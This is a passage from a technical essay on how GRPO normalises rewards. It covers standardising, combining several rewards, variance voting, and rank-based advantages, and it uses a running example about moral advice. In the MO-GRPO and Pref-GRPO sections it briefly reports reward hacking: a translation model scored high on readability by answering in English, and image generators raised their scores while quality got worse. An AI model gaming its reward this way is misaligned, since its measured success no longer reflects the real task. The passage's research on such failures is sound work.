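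With mean-centring, the sign changes in the table above are therefore only sampling noise in the direction of training, and they average out over many groups. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this argument holds only if each reward depends on its own response alone, so it doesn't cover rewards that compare responses within the group.

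### Why dividing by the standard deviation may not be

Dividing by s gives each group its own step size. This increases the weight of groups with closely spaced rewards and reduces the weight of groups with widely spaced rewards. If the two kinds of group tend to favour different sorts of response, the average update can point the wrong way.

Gupta (2026), in *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates*, calculates an exact example with two actions. Action A always earns 0.9. Action B earns 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.8. The policy chooses each half the time. Since A is better on average, training should make B less likely, and the true gradient for B is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.9) = −0.025. When every reward is an independent draw, the expected updates are:

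| Group size | Standardised | Mean-centred |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.150 | −0.0125 |
| 4 | +0.187 | −0.0188 |
| 8 | +0.112 | −0.0219 |
| 16 | +0.006 | −0.0234 |
| 32 | −0.060 | −0.0242 |
| 64 | −0.079 | −0.0246 |

Standardising makes the worse action, B, more likely in groups of up to 16. Groups of two are the simplest case. When a pair contains both actions, B beats A by 0.1 with probability 0.8 and loses by 0.9 with probability 0.2. Mean-centring keeps the sizes of these gaps, so B's average margin over A is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.1, which favours A. Standardising turns every gap into advantages of +1 and −1, so B gains because it wins four mixed pairs in five.

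The error grows at first because a group of four is more likely than a pair to contain both actions. In larger groups, it becomes rare for every B to succeed. The failures then raise the standard deviation, so the gap between 1 and 0.9 is no longer large relative to it. Gupta's formula for very large groups gives an update of about −0.087, which has the right sign.

This is consistent with the result about order. Each action can be read as a kind of advice that covers many texts, whose rewards can differ. Suppose that every response telling the user to be open with the uncle earns 0.9, and that among responses advising the user to withhold the truth, four in five earn 1 and the fifth proposes an outright lie and earns 0. In every group, a text that earns 1 gets a higher advantage than one that earns 0.9, which gets a higher advantage than one that earns 0. The error is in the comparison between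 the two kinds, and a moral verdict is a kind of response rather than a single text.

Enlarging each group corrects the error, but drawing more groups of the same size doesn't, because the error is in the average itself. Gupta checked 540 combinations of group size, probabilities and rewards. The standardised update for independent draws had the wrong sign in 54 of them, and the mean-centred update had the wrong sign in none. The combinations were chosen to expose the mechanism, so 10% is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. The study didn't train a language model.

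Random rewards aren't necessary for a distortion. Yang, Du and colleagues give an example with three actions that always earn 0, 1 and 3. The policy chooses each with probability 1/3 and the group size is two. The gradient for the three actions' logits, which are the raw scores that the policy converts into probabilities, is

$$\tfrac{1}{9}(-4,\,-1,\,5)$$

while the expected standardised update is

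$$\tfrac{1}{9}(-2,\,0,\,2)$$

The average reward is 4/3, so the middle action is slightly below average and training should make it less likely. Training on standardised rewards leaves its probability unchanged because it earns more than one of the other actions and less than the other. The update would be the same if the middle action earned 2, which would put it above average.

Yang, Du and colleagues prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the expected standardised update for each prompt is a positive multiple of the true gradient, provided that the policy is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. On average, every mixed group moves the policy in the same direction, towards correct responses and away from wrong ones, and s affects only the size of the step. This guarantee doesn't hold for reward models that give graded scores to moral advice.

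Even with right-or-wrong rewards, the division changes how much each prompt counts. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO comes close to maximising $\arcsin\sqrt{P}$ on each prompt, where P is the policy's chance of a correct response, instead of P itself. The slope of that function is

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{P(1-P)}}$$

so a small gain in P counts about five times as much on a prompt where P is 0.01 or 0.99 as on one where it is 0.5. *ReAPO* (2026), which trains models that may retry a problem, also finds that the division leaves each prompt's direction alone and gives more weight to problems that need more attempts.

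Dividing by the group's standard deviation can still help in practice. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that it acts as an adaptive step size. For right-or-wrong rewards, they prove that a low reward variance limits how sharply the gradient can change, so longer steps are safe. On maths problems, the division helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters, mainly in the middle of training, when prompts differed most in reward variance. With 7 billion parameters, the difference was not statistically detectable. *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) reports that dividing worked better than either not dividing or dividing by a fixed constant in a driving task whose rewards had different scales in different scenes. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), Dr. GRPO, which omits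 the division, reduces the bias related to difficulty but has noisier gradients.

### What GRPO aims at

Vojnovic and Yun explain why the group size matters so much in Gupta's example. They analyse the policy GRPO would converge to, ignoring its clipping of large updates. In a group of two, the response with the higher reward gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, whatever the size of the difference, and both get 0 if they tie. GRPO therefore maximises the probability of beating a response from the previous version of the policy. Nash learning from human feedback, a method built on pairwise comparisons, has the same objective apart from constants.

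In very large groups, the target becomes

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}[r]}{\sigma(\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

which is the new policy's gain in average reward divided by the spread of rewards under the old policy. Gupta's action B wins 80% of its comparisons with A but has the lower average reward, so small groups favour B and large groups favour A. Choosing the group size is thus partly a choice between rewarding frequent wins and rewarding a high average, although developers usually treat it as a question of cost and noise.

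The spread of rewards, σ, remains in the target however large the group is, and it affects the balance between the reward term and the penalty that keeps the policy close to its reference copy. As the policy concentrates on one kind of response, σ shrinks and the reward term grows relative to the penalty. Vojnovic and Yun analyse a question with two possible answers, each with a fixed reward. In that case, the final probabilities depend on which answer has the higher reward but not on how much higher it is.

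Suppose the reference policy gives each of two answers a probability of 50%, the penalty has a weight of 0.04, and one answer's reward is higher by 0.01. By their formulas, a policy trained with GRPO ends up giving the better answer 98% of the time with groups of two, and over 99.9% of the time with very large groups. The standard objective for learning from human feedback, which uses raw rewards and a slightly different penalty, would lead to only 56%. GRPO can therefore train the policy to give A or B nearly every time, even if they are almost equally good advice for the uncle's case. Omitting the division and using the standard penalty would make the size of the reward gap matter again.

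### Hard and easy prompts

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, prove a different result about right-or-wrong rewards, using their own definition of bias. They compare the mean-centred advantage with the value it would have if the developer subtracted the policy's true chance of success, P, instead of the group mean. A correct response would then have an advantage of 1 − P and a wrong one −P. The average error is exactly zero over all groups, but they calculate it only over groups that contain both correct and wrong responses, because the rest contribute nothing to GRPO training.

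Suppose P is 0.1 and the group size is eight. In 43% of groups every response is wrong, so all advantages are zero. In the remaining groups the average share of correct responses is 17.6% rather than 10%, so the mean that GRPO subtracts is too high by 0.076 on average. In general, the average error in the advantage is negative for hard prompts (those with P below 1/2) and positive for easy ones.

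They also prove that, on average, a correct response to a hard prompt gets too little credit and a wrong response to an easy prompt gets too small a penalty. In the example, a correct response gets an average advantage of 0.79 instead of 0.9. If P is below 1/G, correct responses get too little credit in every group that GRPO learns from, because each of these groups has at least one correct response and so a mean of at least 1/G. Standardising doesn't remove the error. With P at 0.1, a correct response should get a standardised advantage of 3, but the most it can get in a group of eight is 2.65.

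The average error shrinks quickly as groups get larger, unless P is close to 0 or 1. When P is 0.1, increasing the group size from eight responses to 64 reduces the average error from 0.076 to about 0.0001. For graded rewards, the error appears whenever the rule for keeping a group, such as requiring a minimum gap between its rewards, changes the average of the group means.

This bias does not contradict the earlier proof that subtracting the mean is harmless. The groups left out of the average would have contributed nothing to training, so leaving them out makes a prompt's expected update larger without changing its direction. The bias can therefore affect how much one prompt counts relative to another, but not which responses to a given prompt mean-centred training favours on average.

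To correct the bias, Yang, Chen and colleagues reweight advantages according to how a prompt's success rate compares with the policy's recent accuracy. With GRPO on a small Qwen model, this raised average accuracy over five sets of maths problems from 46.5% to 48.7%. On one of those sets, the gain came mostly from the hardest problems. They regard this as indirect evidence of the bias, because giving more weight to rare successes on hard problems might help even if the original estimates were exact.

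## Training on several rewards, each standardised separately

Developers often train a language model on several rewards at once, such as correctness, format and length, or the honesty and welfare scores of the running case. GRPO uses one advantage per response, so they have to combine the rewards. They can add the rewards and then standardise the total, or standardise each reward within the group and then add. If they standardise before adding, a third response can reverse the order of A and B.

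### Adding first or standardising first

To add first, the developers multiply each reward by its weight, sum the results for each response, and standardise the sums:

$$T_i = \sum_k w_k\, r_{k,i}, \qquad \hat A_i = \frac{T_i - \bar T}{s_T}$$

Here $r_{k,i}$ is the reward that reward model k gives response i. The total T works like a single reward, so other responses can't reverse the order of two responses' advantages.

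To standardise first, they apply the weights to advantages that each reward model has produced on its own:

$$\hat A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \bar r_k}{s_k}$$

For the original four responses the two procedures give:

| Response | Honesty model alone | Adding first | Standardising first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: tell him | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.28 |
| B: withhold it | −1.40 | −1.40 | −0.28 |
| C: ask what he wants to know | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
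| D: hint at it | −0.20 | −0.23 | −0.20 |

Adding the scores before standardising them gives almost the same advantages as ignoring the welfare model. The honesty scores are spread ten times as widely as the welfare scores, so they dominate the total even though the welfare model has 0.4 of the weight.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is very large, adding the rewards before standardising makes each reward's correlation with the final advantage equal to its standard deviation divided by that of the total. For two equally weighted rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Standardising first makes both 0.71. *Two is better than one* (2026) found this imbalance in a training run that combined a score for agreement among answers with a score for the model's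 confidence. With the scores added first, the confidence score's contribution to the gradient was about ten times as large, and accuracy fell.

### A fifth response reverses the order

When the developers standardise first, the gap between two responses x and y is

$$\hat A_x - \hat A_y = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{s_k}\,(r_{k,x} - r_{k,y})$$

Each reward therefore has an effective weight of $w_k/s_k$, and the spread $s_k$ depends on the whole group. In the running example, the effective weights are 0.6/5 = 0.12 for honesty and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for welfare. A is 14 points ahead on honesty and 1.4 behind on welfare, so its lead is 0.12 × 14 − 0.8 × 1.4 = 0.56.

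Suppose the policy also generates E, which withholds the truth and invents a story. The honesty model scores E at −11 and the welfare model scores it at 0.9.

| Response | Honesty | Welfare | Advantage without E | Advantage with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| B | 3 | 1.7 | −0.28 | 0.46 |
| C | 11 | 1.1 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| D | 9 | 0.9 | −0.20 | 0.13 |
| E | −11 | 0.9 | – | −1.13 |

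A falls from first place to fourth and B rises from last to first, although no score has changed and neither reward model ranks E above B. E's low honesty score widens the spread of those scores from 5 to 9.5, so A's 14-point lead on honesty counts for about half as much. The spread of the welfare scores shrinks slightly, so B's lead on welfare counts for more. If the developers had added the scores before standardising, A would still have led B, with a total of 10.32 against 2.48.

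With these weights and scores, A ranks above B only if the honesty spread is less than 15 times the welfare spread. Adding E raises the ratio of the two spreads from 10 to about 21. As with the Borda count, a reversal can happen only if the reward models rank the two responses differently.

A reversal can't occur in a group of two. After standardisation, each reward model gives +1 to the response it scores higher and −1 to the other, so the response scored higher by reward models with more total weight wins, exactly as under the Borda count. In larger groups, the sizes of the gaps between scores also matter.

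The effect is limited for rewards that only mark a response right or wrong, because their spreads can't differ much. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) point out that such a reward has only two possible non-zero spreads in a group of four responses, 0.50 and 0.58 by their formula. They conclude that the change in weights matters mainly for continuous rewards.

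In larger groups it can matter for right-or-wrong rewards as well. The spread is largest when half the group passes, and the smallest nonzero spread occurs when only one response passes or only one fails. The largest spread is $G/(2\sqrt{G-1})$ times the smallest nonzero one. Suppose A passes only the honesty test and B passes only the welfare test. In a group of four, B can overtake A only if the honesty model's weight is below 0.54. The limit rises to 0.602 in a group of eight, so a weight of 0.6 is just low enough. In a group of 64 it is 0.80.

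Sampling a larger group reduces the noise in the spreads, but they still depend on the policy. Suppose the policy generates A, B, C and D equally often and a response like E with probability q. In a very large group, the ratio of the spreads passes 15 when q is about 0.07. B therefore gets a higher advantage than A if more than about 7% of the policy's responses propose inventing a story, and sampling more responses does not change this.

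### The case for standardising each reward: GDPO

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, make the best-known case for standardising rewards before adding them. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, standardises each reward within the group, adds the weighted results, and then rescales the sums across the whole training batch, which doesn't change the order within a group.

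Liu and colleagues' main example has two responses and two rewards, each 0 or 1. In one group the responses have total rewards of 0 and 1, and in another 0 and 2. If developers add the rewards before standardising, GRPO assigns −0.71 and +0.71 in both groups. (Liu and colleagues use G − 1 in the variance; the formula used so far gives −1 and +1.) GRPO therefore reinforces a response that satisfies both rewards no more strongly than one that satisfies only one. GDPO assigns −0.71 and +0.71 in the first group but −1.41 and +1.41 in the second.

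The example shows that information is lost, but it doesn't show that standardising each reward separately is the only remedy. Subtracting the mean of the totals without dividing gives ±0.5 and ±1, which also separates the two groups and keeps menu independence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that, in larger groups, omitting the division only slightly increases the number of distinct advantage values over GRPO, while GDPO produces many more.

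Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) use GDPO to train image-captioning models in *BalCapRL*. They prove that adding the rewards before standardising gives responses with the same total the same advantage, while standardising each reward first generally doesn't. They regard treating such responses alike as a defect, but it is one only if the reward weights fail to express what the developers want. Otherwise, two responses with the same total are equally good, and giving them different advantages is not more accurate.

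One of Liu and colleagues' examples is also wrong. They state that GDPO gives non-zero advantages to three responses that each have a total of 1, with rewards of (1, 1, 0) from one scorer and (0, 0, 1) from the other. With equal weights, all three advantages are zero because the two sets of standardised rewards cancel. Responses with equal totals can still receive different advantages when there are three or more rewards.

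The stronger evidence comes from training. Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on three tasks:

- **Tool calling.** Small Qwen models learned to call external tools, with a reward from −3 to 3 for correct calls and a reward of 0 or 1 for format. The results are averages over five runs.
- **Mathematics.** Three models received one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens.
- **Coding.** A model with 7 billion parameters received rewards for passing tests and for short correct programs, and in some runs a third reward for programs that run without errors.

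The table gives some of the results. AIME is a US mathematics competition, and Taco is a set of programming problems.

| Task and model size | Measure | GRPO, adding first | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5 billion | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool calling, 3 billion | Accuracy | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| | Correct format | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| AIME, 1.5 billion | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
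| | Over the length limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, 7 billion | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the length limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Taco, two rewards | Tests passed | 45.1% | 48.4% |
| Taco, three rewards | Tests passed | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| | Programs with errors | 30.0% | 28.0% |

The AIME rows are the most favourable to GDPO. Across three models and five sets of maths problems, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of the fifteen comparisons, less accurate in four and equal in one, and it exceeded the length limit less often in all fifteen. In coding with two rewards, GDPO's programs passed more tests on all four problem sets, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. With three rewards, the pass rates were nearly the same, but GDPO's programs had fewer errors.

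In the tool-calling experiment, subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation gave 29.3% accuracy, close to GRPO's, but the model never produced the correct format. The wider range of the correctness reward can't fully explain this failure, because ordinary GRPO gives the two rewards the same relative weights within each group as this method does, and its model produced the correct format 76.3% of the time.

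Other groups report mixed results. *Multi-GRPO* (2025) trained an image generator on three rewards and tried to match separate standardisation by raising the weight of one reward to 4, 7 and 10. Each increase improved that reward but worsened the other two, and separate standardisation gave a better balance. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes four failed variants of GDPO, none of which beat a baseline with a single combined reward. The plain version used five rewards, and the paper attributes its failure to standardising all of them, which diluted the signal for correctness. A second variant learned nothing, which the paper also attributes to a diluted signal. The other two had technical problems (one was unstable and crashed, and the other ran out of memory), so they are weaker evidence against the method.

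### MO-GRPO and a fixed scale

Ichihara and colleagues proposed almost the same remedy a few months before GDPO. MO-GRPO standardises each reward within the group and adds the results with equal weights, without GDPO's final rescaling. They were concerned with reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward while failing at the task.

In one experiment, small models were trained to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more. When the developers added the two rewards before standardising them, a Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In some cases it scored high on readability by answering in simple English instead of Japanese. A separate language model used as a judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of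 the time. This rose to 68.8% with MO-GRPO, which standardises each reward before adding them. For two other models, the rate rose from 53.0% to 88.8% and from 66.0% to 76.8%.

When the Llama model was trained to translate into Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs after GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% after MO-GRPO. Much of this was due to a fault in the readability reward. When Ichihara and colleagues added a penalty for outputs in the wrong language, the figures fell to 1.2% and 0.6%, and the judge's preference rates were 71.5% for GRPO and 74.0% for MO-GRPO.

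They also tried estimating each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on an earlier set of translations, and keeping those values fixed throughout training. This also prevented reward hacking and performed only slightly worse than MO-GRPO. They conclude that putting the rewards on a reasonable scale matters more than standardising them within each group. The result is relevant to menu independence because, with fixed values, a response's score no longer depends on the rest of its group. They caution that the values vary between kinds of text, such as news and social media, which could make training unstable.

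The experiments in both papers measure the performance of the trained model. Neither paper tests whether changing the rest of the group can reverse the order of two fixed responses. Ichihara and colleagues prove that MO-GRPO "preserves" the order of responses within the same group when someone multiplies a reward by a positive number or adds a constant to it. The example with E doesn't contradict this, because there the rewards stay the same and the group changes.

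### Variance voting and the doomsday trolley

Before its final rescaling, GDPO computes the same sum as variance voting, which MacAskill and his co-authors recommend for moral theories that share no unit. Variance voting standardises each theory's scores, weights them by the credence in that theory, and picks the option with the highest total. In GDPO, reward models replace theories, weights replace credences, and sampled responses replace options.

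Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, had already built agents that use variance voting and tested them for dependence on irrelevant alternatives. Their agents move around small grids based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent reaches a switch that diverts it towards one bystander. Harm to anyone counts under the utilitarian theory, while only harm that the agent causes counts under the deontological theory.

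In a second version, the agent can also trigger a "doomsday" event that harms a large number of people. Both theories rank doomsday last, and the trained agent never chose it. Yet adding this option changed the agent's decision from switching to doing nothing for many combinations of credence and X.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with ten people on the track and the three options treated as one group. The votes below assume a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism.

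| Option | Utilitarian value | Deontological value | Vote without doomsday | Vote with doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | −1 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.73 |
| Doomsday | −300 | −10 | – | −1.41 |

Without doomsday, the standard deviation is 4.5 for the utilitarian values and 0.5 for the deontological ones. Each theory gives +1 to the option it prefers and −1 to the other, so switching wins if utilitarianism has a credence above 0.50. Doomsday raises the standard deviations to about 138.9 and 4.5. The utilitarian spread has grown 31-fold and the deontological spread only ninefold. Switching now requires

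$$C \times \frac{9}{138.9} > (1 - C) \times \frac{1}{4.5}$$

where C is the credence in utilitarianism. This holds only if C is above about 0.77. An agent whose credence in utilitarianism is between 0.50 and 0.77 would save nine more people if doomsday were impossible, and does nothing if it is possible.

Ecoffet and Lehman report different figures because they average each theory's variance over the situations the agent encounters, with X drawn from 1 to 10. Averaging changes the threshold even without doomsday. When two options are standardised as their own group, the threshold is 0.50 whether the trolley threatens two people or ten, whereas averaging makes a theory's vote stronger when more is at stake. In a simplified version with a single decision, averaging puts the threshold for ten people at about 0.37 without doomsday and 0.78 with it. So averaging doesn't remove the problem, because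 doomsday is available in every situation.

Removing doomsday before the vote would work in this example because both theories rank it last. Ecoffet and Lehman object that a third theory with a tiny credence might favour doomsday, which would then have to be put back. They also tested Nash voting, in which each theory has a budget of votes and uses it strategically. Including doomsday didn't affect Nash voting, but in a different trolley problem Nash voting never chose a compromise that was neither theory's favourite.

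They attribute the failure to Arrow's theorem, reasoning that a method which always respects unanimous preferences must violate independence. That claim is too strong for menu independence. A weighted sum of the theories' raw scores respects unanimity, gives every theory some influence and never lets a third option reverse the ranking of two others. But it requires the scores to share a common unit, and variance voting exists because they don't. Variance voting takes its unit from the options on the menu, so the doomsday option can affect the result.

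### Which weights the training follows

Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, state the problem as a proposition in October 2026. If the developers add first, the relative weights of the rewards are exactly the chosen ones. If they standardise first, the training follows a different set of weights:

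$$\tilde w_k = \frac{w_k/s_k}{\sum_j w_j/s_j}$$

These weights change whenever the policy changes the spreads. If no two rewards have the same spread, these weights match the chosen ones only when one reward has all the weight. In the running example, the chosen weights of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.13 and 0.87 for the original four responses, and 0.07 and 0.93 when E is added.

Rownak and colleagues tested this on a controller for a hybrid truck engine, which had to balance six costs, including fuel use and battery wear. They wanted one controller whose behaviour would change with the weights it was given. When they standardised each cost before weighting, its behaviour varied little with them. They retrained that version only once, so the experiment illustrates the proposition but doesn't measure how large the effect usually is.

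Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) make the opposite complaint in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They measure each reward in units of its own standard deviation, so adding the rewards before standardising changes each one's weight from $w_k$ to $w_k s_k / s_T$. In the running case, this makes the honesty model's influence 15 times the welfare model's instead of the intended 1.5 times. Their experiments on driving, mathematics and a grid world favour standardising first, although they note that doing so doesn't exactly preserve the original objective.

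The two papers use the same algebra but differ on what a weight should measure. Rownak and colleagues had already divided each cost by a fixed constant for the engine, so a weight had a definite meaning before training began. Developers who combine moral theories have no such constants. A weight of 0.6 on raw honesty scores means little if nobody can say how many honesty points equal one welfare point. Standardising first at least makes the weight a share of influence, but only within the group of responses the policy happens to generate.

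A reward's weight only approximates its share of influence. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) shows that a reward's overall influence under GDPO also depends on how many groups it varies in, because a reward that is constant within a group contributes nothing there. Olaleye and colleagues add that when two rewards are positively correlated, the sum counts their shared variation twice. Their correction removes the overlap but can overcorrect. With weights of 1 and 0.3, it gives the lighter reward a negative weight once the correlation exceeds 0.55. In one maths experiment with two nearly identical rewards, training with this correction reduced the lighter one from 0.67 to 0.13.

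Weights that change with the policy can also prevent it from settling. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case with two theories, each with a credence of 0.5, that disagree about a first decision. Whichever action the agent chooses leads to a further situation that changes the theories' spreads, so that the other action wins the next vote. An agent that always takes the winning action therefore keeps alternating between the two. Choosing each action half the time would be stable, and they conjecture that a method that trains action probabilities, as GRPO does, would reach that point.

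## Training on ranks or win rates within the group

Training on ranks stops one extreme score from changing how much each reward model counts. Response E still ranks last under the honesty model, but a score of −11 now has the same effect as −1,100. The gap between two responses instead depends on how many others rank between them, as in the Borda count.

### Why designers discard the size of a reward

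*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reward model trained on comparisons predicts which of two responses is better more reliably than it predicts how much better. The paper describes the sizes of the model's scores, which GRPO uses, as noisy and poorly calibrated. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) adds that the scores have no fixed range, which makes the group's mean and standard deviation unstable.

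Nearly equal scores also cause problems. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained image generators with reward models that gave almost the same score to every image in a group. Standardising magnified these small differences, so scores kept rising during training while the images became oversaturated or unnaturally dark.

These complaints are about actual reward models. In principle, the size of a difference in scores has a clear meaning under the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts that annotators will prefer the higher-scoring response 52% of the time when the difference is 0.1 and 88% of the time when it is 2. Ranks can treat both as a difference of one place. *HumorGen* (2026) initially kept standardised scores for this reason, but these were so skewed that the median advantage was −0.48. Switching to ranks moved the median to zero. The order is also open to question, since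 Halpern and colleagues showed that it depends on which responses the annotators compared.

### Evenly spaced advantages

GOPO, short for group ordinal policy optimization, changes only the advantage in GRPO. It sorts the group by reward, gives the best response +2 and the worst −2, and spaces the others evenly:

$$\hat A_i = 2 - (\text{rank}_i - 1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}$$

For the four original responses and the honesty model alone, this gives:

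| Response | Honesty score | Standardised advantage | GOPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: tell him | 17 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| C: ask what he wants to know | 11 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| D: hint at it | 9 | −0.20 | −0.67 |
| B: withhold it | 3 | −1.40 | −2.00 |

If k other responses fall between two responses, those two are 1 + k places apart, and the gap between their advantages is

$$\frac{4(1+k)}{G-1}$$

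The gap always favours the response with the higher reward, so other responses can't reverse the order under a single reward model. But the gap is now based on sample counts rather than differences in quality. A beats C by six points and C beats D by two, yet both gaps are 1.33. If the policy also generates a response that the honesty model scores at 10, the gap between C and D grows to 2. If the extra response scores 20 instead, the gap shrinks to 1.

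Ranks also don't solve the problem of bunched scores. A group of nearly identical responses still gets the full range from +2 to −2. If the reward model's order among them is mostly noise, the update is mostly noise too.

### GOPO against GRPO

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using 128 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. The tasks were summarising posts, chatting and following instructions. For the first two, GPT-5 compared outputs from the GOPO and GRPO models after the same amount of training. It judged five criteria, including helpfulness and correctness, and the majority of these decided the winner. The table shows GOPO's win rate at the end of training, as a range over three sampling temperatures.

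| Model size | Summaries | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 53–58% | 50–54% |
| 4 billion | 49–54% | 52–55% |
| 8 billion | 54–58% | 56–59% |

Across all checkpoints, GOPO won between 46% and 62% of comparisons with GRPO. With the largest model, it won more than half the summary comparisons at every checkpoint and temperature, but less than half the chat comparisons in 5 of 24 cases. GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. At that point, its outputs won 50–53% of comparisons with those of the fully trained GRPO model.

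Part of this speed may come from larger updates rather than from better information. The average squared advantage is 1 under standardisation but

$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

under GOPO, which is 1.71 in a group of eight. Choi and colleagues prove that the random part of each update grows in the same proportion, and they link this to GOPO's faster drift from the reference policy. Their comparisons match the number of training steps, not the amount of drift, so a GRPO run with larger steps might close some of the gap.

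### What rank training favours on average

GOPO computes a response's advantage from its rank, and the result is exactly four times the share of its groupmates that it beats, minus two. Averaged over many groups, the advantage is therefore four times the probability that the response outscores a fresh sample from the policy, minus two, whatever the group size. Vojnovic and Yun found that GRPO in groups of two maximises the probability of beating a response from the previous policy. Apart from clipping and the penalty for drift, GOPO aims to maximise the same probability at every group size.

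This changes the conclusion from Gupta's example, in which action A always earns 0.9 and action B earns 1 with 80% probability and 0 otherwise. With standardised rewards, training favoured B, the worse action, in groups of up to 16 but corrected itself in groups of 32. With ranks, B outscores a fresh sample 65% of the time and A 35%, counting ties as half. On the scale used earlier, the expected update for B is +0.30 at every group size, so using larger groups doesn't correct the preference for B.

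This is an error only if the sizes of the reward model's scores mean something. If a score of 0 marks an outright lie to the uncle, training on ranks counts the lie as one lost comparison, however bad it is. But if the sizes are noise, winning four comparisons in five is the best evidence available.

Ranking can also penalise a good response if the rest of its group is better. Niu and colleagues convert each rank to a number between 0 and 1, which is again the share of the other responses in the group that it beats. They point out that a correct solution can get a negative advantage if it ranks low. For problems with checkable answers, they set a minimum advantage for correct responses and a maximum for wrong ones. Moral advice has no answer key, so there is no comparable way to decide which responses should get the minimum.

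### The Borda reversal inside training

With several reward models, developers can rank the group under each one, compute GOPO's advantages and add them using the credence weights. Since the weights sum to one, the result is

$$\sum_k w_k \hat A_k(x) = \frac{4\,B(x)}{G-1} - 2$$

where B(x) is the Borda score. Training therefore inherits the reversal that response E caused in best-of-n selection:

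| Response | Advantage in a group of A and B | Advantage in a group of A, B and E |
|---|---|---|
| A: tell him | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| B: withhold it | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| E: withhold it and invent a story | – | −1.2 |

Without E, training suppresses B. With E in the group, training reinforces B twice as strongly as A.

A reversal in one group matters less here than in best-of-n, because training averages over many groups. A response's average advantage depends only on its weighted win rate against the policy. Suppose the policy generates only responses like A, B and E. Against a rival like A or B, A's weighted chance of winning is 0.1 higher than B's. Against a rival like E, B's chance is 1 and A's is 0.6. B therefore has the higher average advantage only if more than 20% of the policy's responses resemble E.

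Training also changes that percentage. E does worse than A against every kind of rival, so rank training keeps making E rarer relative to A. Once E falls below 20%, A regains the lead, and with enough training A would win. If training stops early, or the penalty for drift keeps responses like E common, B keeps its gain.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin et al., 2026) uses a related sum but keeps the size of each comparison score. Its preference model compares every pair of responses on three learned dimensions, which roughly separate qualities such as factual accuracy from fluency. For each dimension, the method averages a response's scores against the seven other responses in its group and standardises the averages. It then adds the results across dimensions, with weights that depend on the prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way reached a length-adjusted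 win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat answers, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with a single reward.

Their argument that the gradient stays unbiased because the advantages in each group sum to zero is invalid. GRPO's mean-centred advantages sum to zero for every reward, including group-dependent rewards for which the average update points the wrong way, as the theorem below shows.

### Rewards that are comparisons

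GOPO needs a reward for each response before it can rank them. Other methods have a judge compare the responses directly. Wang, Li and colleagues have a model compare every pair of images in a group and use each image's win rate as its GRPO reward. On their own benchmark for image generators, this improved the overall score by 5.84 percentage points. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does the same for text, with the number of wins as the reward.

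If the judge is transitive and never declares a tie, these methods are GOPO with a different step size. The win rates in a group of eight are then always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.327. Standardising them gives advantages from −1.53 to +1.53, which are GOPO's advantages divided by 1.31. Wang, Zhu and colleagues state that differences in the number of wins reflect differences in quality, but this is true only if quality is spread evenly over the samples. Otherwise, the differences reflect how many responses the policy happened to generate between the two being compared.

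The argument for win rates is that models that write out a judgment compare responses better than they score them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained such a model and a conventional reward model on the same data. The model that wrote judgments ranked responses much better, but most of this advantage disappeared when they used the probability of its verdict as a training reward. When they counted wins instead, the trained policy's score rose from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval2 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on ArenaHardV2, a harder set of requests.

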